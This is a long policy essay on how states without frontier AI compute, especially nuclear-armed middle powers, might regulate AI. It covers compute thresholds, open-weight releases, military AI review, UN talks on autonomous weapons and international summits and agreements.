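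Even an army that crossed these lines would usually escape the European rules. The AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the exemption covers French and foreign armies alike. Mistral still has duties under the Act for the general-purpose models it offers in the EU, even if the French armed forces are among its customers. If it built a separate system only for them, the Act would not apply to that system.

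### Why training compute is a poor guide, even at the frontier

Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds as a proxy for danger because a company can estimate a model's compute before training it, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra compute.

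Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, since "most" does not rule out larger models and one model above the threshold is enough to qualify. But the law requires a report only for each new frontier model, so it would not require one for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company with an equally capable model could choose not to.

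Better algorithms make the problem worse each year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year, which is only an assumption, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in two years, and will drop below the European threshold shortly afterwards. Thresholds based on training also ignore the computation a model does while it answers. A user can often get better results by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts.

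Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 104 billion active parameters, would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about 160 trillion. Developers now commonly train on tens of trillions of tokens, so Kimi K3 is probably above the European threshold and below the American one, unless its later training used an unusually large amount of compute. K2-Horizon, another open-weight model, is below both at about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

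In 2024, California debated SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Critics objected that a fixed threshold could eventually catch routine development and miss smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The legislature partly accepted this objection in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, though any change would require the legislature to act.

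The EU has more flexibility because the Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk when its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. That seems better than lowering the threshold, which would bring in many harmless models, but it requires someone to test the smaller models and notice the dangerous ones.

### Could the adopting states' own laws fill the gap?

The best evidence on this comes from Schwab and colleagues, who studied nineteen countries and territories and the EU itself. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on general-purpose AI and recorded each relevant provision separately. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing in an area. Outside experts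 checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty have rules in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Most of the rest are guidance, strategies or bills. Japan and Kenya, for example, cover all four areas with no binding instruments.

Testing is the clearest case. Of 136 provisions on it, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, probably because the Korean article only requires companies to try to have certain systems certified. Either way, a developer outside the EU faces at most a weak duty to test. Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would impose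 stronger duties, but none has passed.

Only eleven provisions on risk assessment mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Six of those apply before a model is released, five of them European and one from a voluntary scheme in Singapore. Fewer than a quarter of all provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so a regulator usually can't act until someone misuses a system.

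These counts need some caution. Schwab and colleagues chose the sample for variety, and it includes only four of the seven nuclear-armed states without frontier compute (Britain, France, India and Israel). They also based their categories partly on EU law, which makes that law look more complete. Whether a provision is binding doesn't show how much effect it has. Some binding provisions can be trivial, while voluntary guidance can be effective in practice, as in Japan, where an expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance as an order.

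Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security. They found exemptions for these fields across the sample, and many military rules are secret, so a rule that seems to be missing might be unpublished. Their map therefore can't show whether armies have adequate rules of their own, but it does show that one shouldn't expect civilian AI law to regulate military AI. This gap is odd because a government has far more power over its own army than over an American AI company.

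### The argument for regulating only the frontier

The argument for focusing rules on frontier developers has four premises: dangerous abilities appear first in frontier models, only a few companies can build those models, safeguards added by those companies protect everyone downstream, and the delay before others catch up gives the world time to prepare. If all four hold, rules for a handful of companies deal with most of the danger and place little burden on anyone else. Belfield (2024) sets out the first two premises in detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

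Dangerous abilities in general models have mostly appeared at the frontier first. Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits before any open-weight model could, and a law requiring its developer to report this would have given other countries several months' warning. But some military dangers never appear at the frontier. It didn't take a frontier developer to invent drones that pick their own targets, and nobody outside an army can test how a model behaves once it has been given that army's war plans. A test of the original model may also miss abilities that somebody adds later.

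**Watching a few companies may not be enough.** Belfield expected training to become so expensive that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. A training run in 2030 might take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in the supply chain for these chips have only one to three companies, fewer than for the equipment that nuclear export controls cover. But Belfield also wrote that the case for this approach would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that they have. There are still few companies at the frontier, but a university in Abu Dhabi can train a useful open-weight model, and many armies can alter one.

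The third premise, that **safeguards carry downstream**, is largely right for closed models, because the developer can improve its filters for every customer at once. It mostly fails for open-weight models, because an army that hosts the model itself can run it without the filters and refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, but it only slightly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to build exploits.

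**The lag gives time to prepare.** A few months is long enough to repair a browser but far too short to replace a hospital's old computers or develop a vaccine. The lag also helps only if somebody uses it, and none of the American laws described here requires anyone outside the companies to prepare or ensures that warnings reach the people who need them. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records and lets state officials share them with the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 and New York from 2028. The developers' own published risk summaries are more useful to a ministry in Nairobi than these totals, if they are detailed enough.

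The argument therefore gives good reasons to regulate frontier developers first. They have the most capable models and the money to test them, and they see new dangers first. Regulating every small company that adapts a model would cost a great deal and uncover little. But the argument is a much weaker case for regulating only frontier developers. The first premise supports early warning, but the rules can protect people from a self-hosted model only if the third premise holds, and open weights undermine it.

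### What could supplement the frontier rules?

The weakness of compute thresholds matters less for decisions about publishing a model's weights. A regulator has to stop a dangerous training run before anyone knows what the model can do, but it can wait for test results before deciding whether the company may publish the weights. A law could therefore set **conditions on release** based on measured abilities, regardless of training compute. The developer would fine-tune a copy to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and have outsiders check the results. If the copy could build working exploits for well-defended software, the company might have to delay the release or give defenders access first.

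Delaying the release of open weights would address the problem at the last point when anyone still can, but it has two serious drawbacks. The Chinese government would have to take part, since Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models and one uncontrolled release is enough to create the risk. A delay would also hurt states that need these models for defence, while the richest countries kept using closed ones. A short delay tied to a specific ability seems easier to justify than a general ban on open weights.

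**Duties on hosts** would apply to cloud companies and to sites such as Hugging Face. Belfield proposes that cloud companies report large training jobs by foreign customers, building on a 2023 American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be about 500,000 times too high to catch the army's fine-tuning, and one low enough to catch it would also catch a huge number of ordinary customers. Sites could take down models that people have altered to help with weapons, which would slow amateurs and small groups. These duties would barely affect an army with its own servers, because it doesn't need an outside host.

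**Military review** is the only one of these proposals that applies to the army itself. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Russia, Britain, France and North Korea are parties, while India, Pakistan and Israel are not. The requirement clearly covers a drone that selects its own targets, but it may not cover a model that summarises intelligence, because an army can call it office software.

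A government could extend the legal review to any model that informs decisions about force, and require a new review after each round of fine-tuning. It could do this without another state's permission or a change in the AI Act. But the army would usually be reviewing its own system in secret, and a system that passes a legal review can still misread a radar signal. The review would be more useful if the reviewers worked outside the unit that wanted the system and could keep it out of service.

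The remaining option is to **prepare for spread**, assuming that any ability shown by a closed model will reach every country within a year or so. When a developer reports a new ability, governments would start repairing the software it threatens, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or stock up on medical supplies. California and New York could help by sending incident reports to foreign cybersecurity agencies. New York's law allows its officials to share the reports with other governmental bodies, but doesn't specify whether these include foreign ones.

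Preparation works even if a state steals a model, distils one or trains its own. It works best against hacking, where a patch protects every user who installs it. It does less against a state's own weapons laboratory, which may be able to make its own DNA instead of ordering it. It does nothing about a commander who trusts a bad summary. Military review has weaknesses, but it is still the most direct remedy for that danger.

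## What influence do these states have over international rules?

States without frontier compute have so far been better at blocking international rules on AI than at making them. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Brazil and Austria are pushing for limits while Russia and Israel resist them, and none of the four hosts a frontier developer. Governments find it easier to agree on civilian AI, but those agreements mostly exclude military uses.

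### Votes and vetoes on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Just Security explains that its expert group on autonomous weapons dates from 2016 and that anyone can attend, but only the treaty's 128 parties have a vote. They decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a text. If each party had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be

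0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28 per cent.

Some of the same states object to a treaty on killer robots year after year. Russia, India and the United States already doubted the need for one in 2021, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

The parties met again in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on limits, the Associated Press reports. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Britain,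 France and Germany also resisted being bound, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a *Guardian* report.

The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. It gives supporters a deadline and a mandate to draft one, but any party can still block the result in 2028.

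No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily there. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) reports that the first vote, in the Assembly's disarmament committee, was 164 for and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. Two years later the full Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The resolutions are not binding, and although they show how isolated the opponents are, that isolation has not yet persuaded Russia to give way in Geneva.

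In the 2024 vote, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Fifteen states abstained, including China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Ukraine. India had voted against the 2023 resolution, arguing that the weapons convention was the right place for the subject and that a binding instrument would be premature. Russia says that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Both positions keep the decision in a forum where India and Russia each have a veto, though their stated reasons may still be sincere.

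The supporters could also leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as other groups did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The landmine treaty has more than 160 parties and made the weapon disreputable even in some countries that never joined. But Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, the United States and China stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. All but Finland had also abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. A treaty that Russia refuses to join may therefore also lose the states next to Russia.

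Even a strong treaty would probably cover only weapons. It could ban a drone that picks its own human targets, but it would not cover a language model that summarises intelligence for a general.

### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, that covers every military use of AI, including decision support. The first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, each produced a non-binding text that about 60 states endorsed. The United States endorsed both texts, while China endorsed only the first.

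Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the third summit on military AI, held in A Coruña in February 2026. Capacity reports that 35 of the 85 states attending signed, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. According to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories agreed that governments should assess the risks of military AI in more detail and document decisions so that someone remains accountable for the use of automated weapons.

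Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said one reason for the drop was that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text (Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). The American and Chinese refusals probably made other states hesitate too, as Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests.

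The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". A state that leaves its military AI unrestricted gains an advantage if its rival holds back, and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't. Both therefore go ahead, although both would be safer if neither did. This describes a ban on a useful weapon quite well, especially since nobody can easily check what software a drone runs. It fits record-keeping and testing less well, because an army that tests its own systems benefits whether or not its rival does the same. The 35 signatories mostly agreed to measures like record-keeping and testing, so the other 50 had less to lose by signing than the comparison suggests.

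An expert commission that advised the summits went further, proposing in September 2025 that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike and that states should set up a permanent dialogue on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Netherlands has also taken military AI to the General Assembly. A United Nations transcript shows that in 2025 its delegate presented a resolution, with 63 co-sponsors, that proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. That is a modest result, but it brings in states that stay away from the summits.

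Gupta wants middle powers to act as a bloc at the summits. Among other things, Gupta proposes that contracts forbid suppliers from withdrawing military AI services during a war and require them to disclose any important change in a model's abilities. A state in India's position has good reason to want these terms. But the ban on withdrawal, while protecting the buyer from the supplier, would also remove one of the few ways an outsider can stop an army that is misusing a model.

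### Forums that leave armies out

Governments have made more progress on civilian AI than on military AI, partly because they have agreed not to discuss military uses in the civilian talks. The table includes the two military forums for comparison.

| Forum | Latest result | Who objected or stayed out | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN weapons convention | 2026: plan to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules | Weapons only |
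| Military AI summits | 2026: non-binding text, 35 signatories | 50 participants, including the United States and China | Covered |
| AI summits | Declarations and voluntary promises by companies | The United States and Britain refused to sign in 2025 | Hardly mentioned |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Panel members appointed in 2026 | The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments | Excluded |
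| Council of Europe convention | Treaty open for signature since 2024 | No African state helped negotiate it | National defence excluded |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Negotiations still to come | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The AI summits show how much a host can influence the agenda. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it on safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks. France, the host in 2025, broadened the agenda to jobs, energy and public access. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text didn't deal adequately with national security. Much of the New Delhi summit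 in February 2026 focused on investment, and Gupta puts the commitments there at $200 billion. None of this required legislation, so each new host could change the focus.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over American objections. A ministry that can't afford its own testers could still learn a lot from the panel about which AI abilities are likely to spread. The dialogue gives every state a seat, including those with no AI industry, but can't bind them. Its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

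The **Council of Europe convention** is the only treaty among these texts. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or their contractors use AI. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

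Britain's **Manchester Compact** is the most ambitious current proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026 and wants the G20 group of the largest economies to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

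The first guardrail would make as much sense for an army's agents as for a company's, but the announcement doesn't mention armed forces. The second and third apply to developers. An army that runs a published model could therefore keep all the promises and still lose control of its system. Britain could ask G20 members to extend the first guardrail to systems they operate themselves, though this would make an agreement harder to reach.

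The G20's membership is useful for this purpose because it includes both frontier states and four of the seven nuclear-armed states that lack frontier compute (Russia, Britain, France and India), though not Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Its declarations aren't binding. Leaders adopted one in Johannesburg in 2025 despite a United States boycott, so the group can act without the United States. Doing so on AI would achieve little, and *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker between governments. He also wants an international agreement before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).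 That order avoids a domestic law that clashes with the eventual agreement, but Britain will be asking other states to accept duties it hasn't imposed at home.

### What markets, machines and testers are worth

Outside formal negotiations, these states' influence depends on what they can offer or withhold. For the European Union, that is access to its market. When it passed strict privacy rules, many companies applied them worldwide because it was cheaper to rebuild their data systems once than to run two versions. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's (2026) argument that this will not happen with AI, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra risk assessments only for European customers. Iradukunda (2025) argues, however, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code has little reason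 to build a less safe version for everyone else.

For catastrophic risk, Iradukunda's point matters more, because testing whether a model can help with pathogens has to happen before release, and the results are useful everywhere. But a supplier can also leave a market, as with Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, which gives no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. Smaller markets have even less bargaining power on their own. Brookings therefore proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others commit to buying AI from one another's companies. This could build alternative suppliers, though it would take years and would not by itself make their models safer.

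The Netherlands has leverage over advanced chip-making because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept these systems out of China since 2019 and has restricted some older ones since 2023, which has seriously held back Chinese chip-making. But it acted under American pressure and in line with American policy. Using this leverage against the United States would risk trade with the Netherlands' most important military ally, and ASML depends on a light source that its subsidiary makes in San Diego. A refusal to deliver new machines would also take time to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the ones they have.

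**Data centres and minerals** have mainly given these states access to AI and its supply chain. The United Arab Emirates offered land, energy and money and got advanced chips, which the American government still licenses. It also got nationwide use of OpenAI's chatbot, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition for the supply of minerals, chips and AI, on the last day of its own summit. In Gupta's view, this formalised India's place in a supply chain that others control. Neither deal is known to have given the Emirates or India a say in how companies test or release their models.

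Britain's testing expertise has brought it closer to those decisions. Its AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when most governments had no access. The European Commission got an offer of access only after talks with Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in late November the institute warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks before announcing the compact. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Testing expertise can therefore get a state a hearing and let it write the first draft of standards, but it can't make a company accept them, and a company that dislikes an evaluation could refuse access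 next time.

The comparison suggests that blocking is so much easier because Russia only has to object to a UN text to block it. Every other source of influence requires a state to pay for something, give up something it wants, or keep a supplier's goodwill.

### Limits on open weights would divide them

Many of these governments want strong open-weight models to remain available and would probably resist a rule that delayed their release. The UN's Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, lists open AI models among the digital public goods that governments should support. The American directive of June 2026 gave these governments another reason to want such models. China also supports open-weight models, at least for now, so a proposal to restrict them might gain little support in the General Assembly.

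*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, though not in building it. A state that takes this advice needs dependable access to good models, and open weights are one way to get it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues more broadly for national strategies that reduce dependence.

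Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours why Washington would dislike it if a coalition of middle powers built a model four months behind the frontier and published its weights. He said Americans would then have four months to prepare their defences before every terrorist and hostile state had the same abilities. American companies would also have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. Open-weight developers in China already have roughly this effect, so the coalition would add less to the danger than the argument implies. But it would make the supply of such models harder to stop, because Beijing could no longer end it alone.

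Governments could support open releases in general and still accept a short delay in releasing models with a specific dangerous ability. In return, the frontier states would have to promise them access to closed models for defence during the delay. Without that promise, a government such as Kenya's or Indonesia's would have little reason to agree.

### Should they try to constrain frontier developers?

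In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that most attempts to shape international rules through middle powers should stop. Safety groups have pushed for laws in the EU and Britain, sought treaty signatories, and urged middle powers to put pressure on Washington. All these efforts try to influence American AI development through middle powers, an approach Leicht says is "growing untenable". As Schwab and colleagues summarise the case, the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and political pressure could easily undermine enforcement against frontier developers. No international text can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Earlier European technology rules took effect abroad while few people were paying attention, which is no longer possible.

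Leicht also thinks that trying to constrain American companies harms the states that do it. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht says that countries without frontier models will by default get all of the risks and few of the benefits. If their diplomats use their limited influence on this effort, they have less left for securing access and preparing their economies. Leicht therefore concludes that governing how people use AI is the workable task.

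It may be too early to judge the EU's influence. It has been able to enforce its duties on frontier developers only since August 2026, and nobody yet knows whether it will use its powers against a large American company. Schwab and colleagues say that states without frontier compute can't write treaties that bind the laboratories, but can set up the incident reporting, shared tests and common definitions that any treaty would need. These states can also close gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty.

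For military use, Leicht's conclusion is stronger than the argument given for it. A government can regulate its own army's use of a published model, but rules on use normally exempt defence. A middle power that followed Leicht's advice and kept that exemption would regulate how hospitals and banks use AI but let the military, the riskiest user, set its own rules.

**Coordination after a crisis.** Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House believe that serious global coordination is impossible for now because private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and institutions can't enforce anything. As Schwab and colleagues describe the paper, this could change only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where states can build on existing institutions.

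After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them respond. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. But the conventions placed no limits on reactors, and they left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

Chatham House's commentary of 3 June 2026 on cyber threats argued that Mythos Preview had already opened a "rare window" for such work. It suggested that middle powers strengthen the network of testing institutes so that it can respond to emergencies, and bargain as a bloc with AI companies, which need their trust and want to avoid a disaster. It also recommended that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain host private channels between Washington and Beijing in case official talks stall. These steps are cheap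 and don't need American consent. A private channel could be very valuable if an agent broke into a rival's military network.

This strategy is weak because governments may respond to a crisis by looking after themselves. Nine days after Chatham House published its commentary, the US government reacted to a jailbreak by cutting off every foreign customer, including allies. The two frontier states could also negotiate only with each other. In May they said they would reopen their talks on AI safety, suspended since 2024. If the first real crisis kills millions of people, any coordination that follows will come too late to save them.

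**Poorer states.** According to Schwab and colleagues, Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026) argue that others underrate the role of Africa, Asia and Latin America in AI governance and push their priorities aside, and that national and regional strategies are the most promising response. The negotiations on the Council of Europe convention provide good evidence of this exclusion. There is also some evidence of influence. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, Kenya helped found the network of testing institutes, and the African Union has had a seat in the G20 since 2023.

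It is unclear whether more influence for these states would reduce catastrophic risk. Many of their governments care most about access to computing power, local languages and a fair share of the benefits, which are reasonable priorities for a country with few clinics or teachers. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted demanding rules but have not yet adopted them. But poorer states would suffer badly from a pandemic or an attack on old software, and few of them have military AI programmes to protect, so they have less reason than Russia, Israel or France to exclude military uses from the rules. Their votes could help end that exclusion in UN forums.

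**A coalition against superintelligence.** In 2025, researchers at the company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI proposed an agreement among middle powers to stop the frontier states from building AI far more capable than humans. Members would ban such work at home, restrict trade in what others need for it, and increase the pressure as more states joined. The best argument for this is that middle powers would share in the worst outcome but have no say in whether to risk it. They also supply things that frontier AI development depends on, including Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips and Japanese chemicals. If the danger is as great as the proposal assumes, even a small chance of success would justify large sacrifices.

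Such a coalition would probably fall apart. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defense, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. Washington could offer any one of them better terms for leaving, and each would know that the others were getting the same offer. Sanctions that hurt American developers more than Chinese ones might also just change who develops more advanced AI first. A coalition has a better chance if Washington and Beijing come to want a limit and need neutral states to verify compliance.

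A halt to frontier development would also not address the AI models that armies already have. It would prevent stronger models from appearing and later spreading as open weights, which is a large benefit if those models would have been dangerous. But a command post that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it for decades, and no current proposal would give anyone the right to inspect the post.
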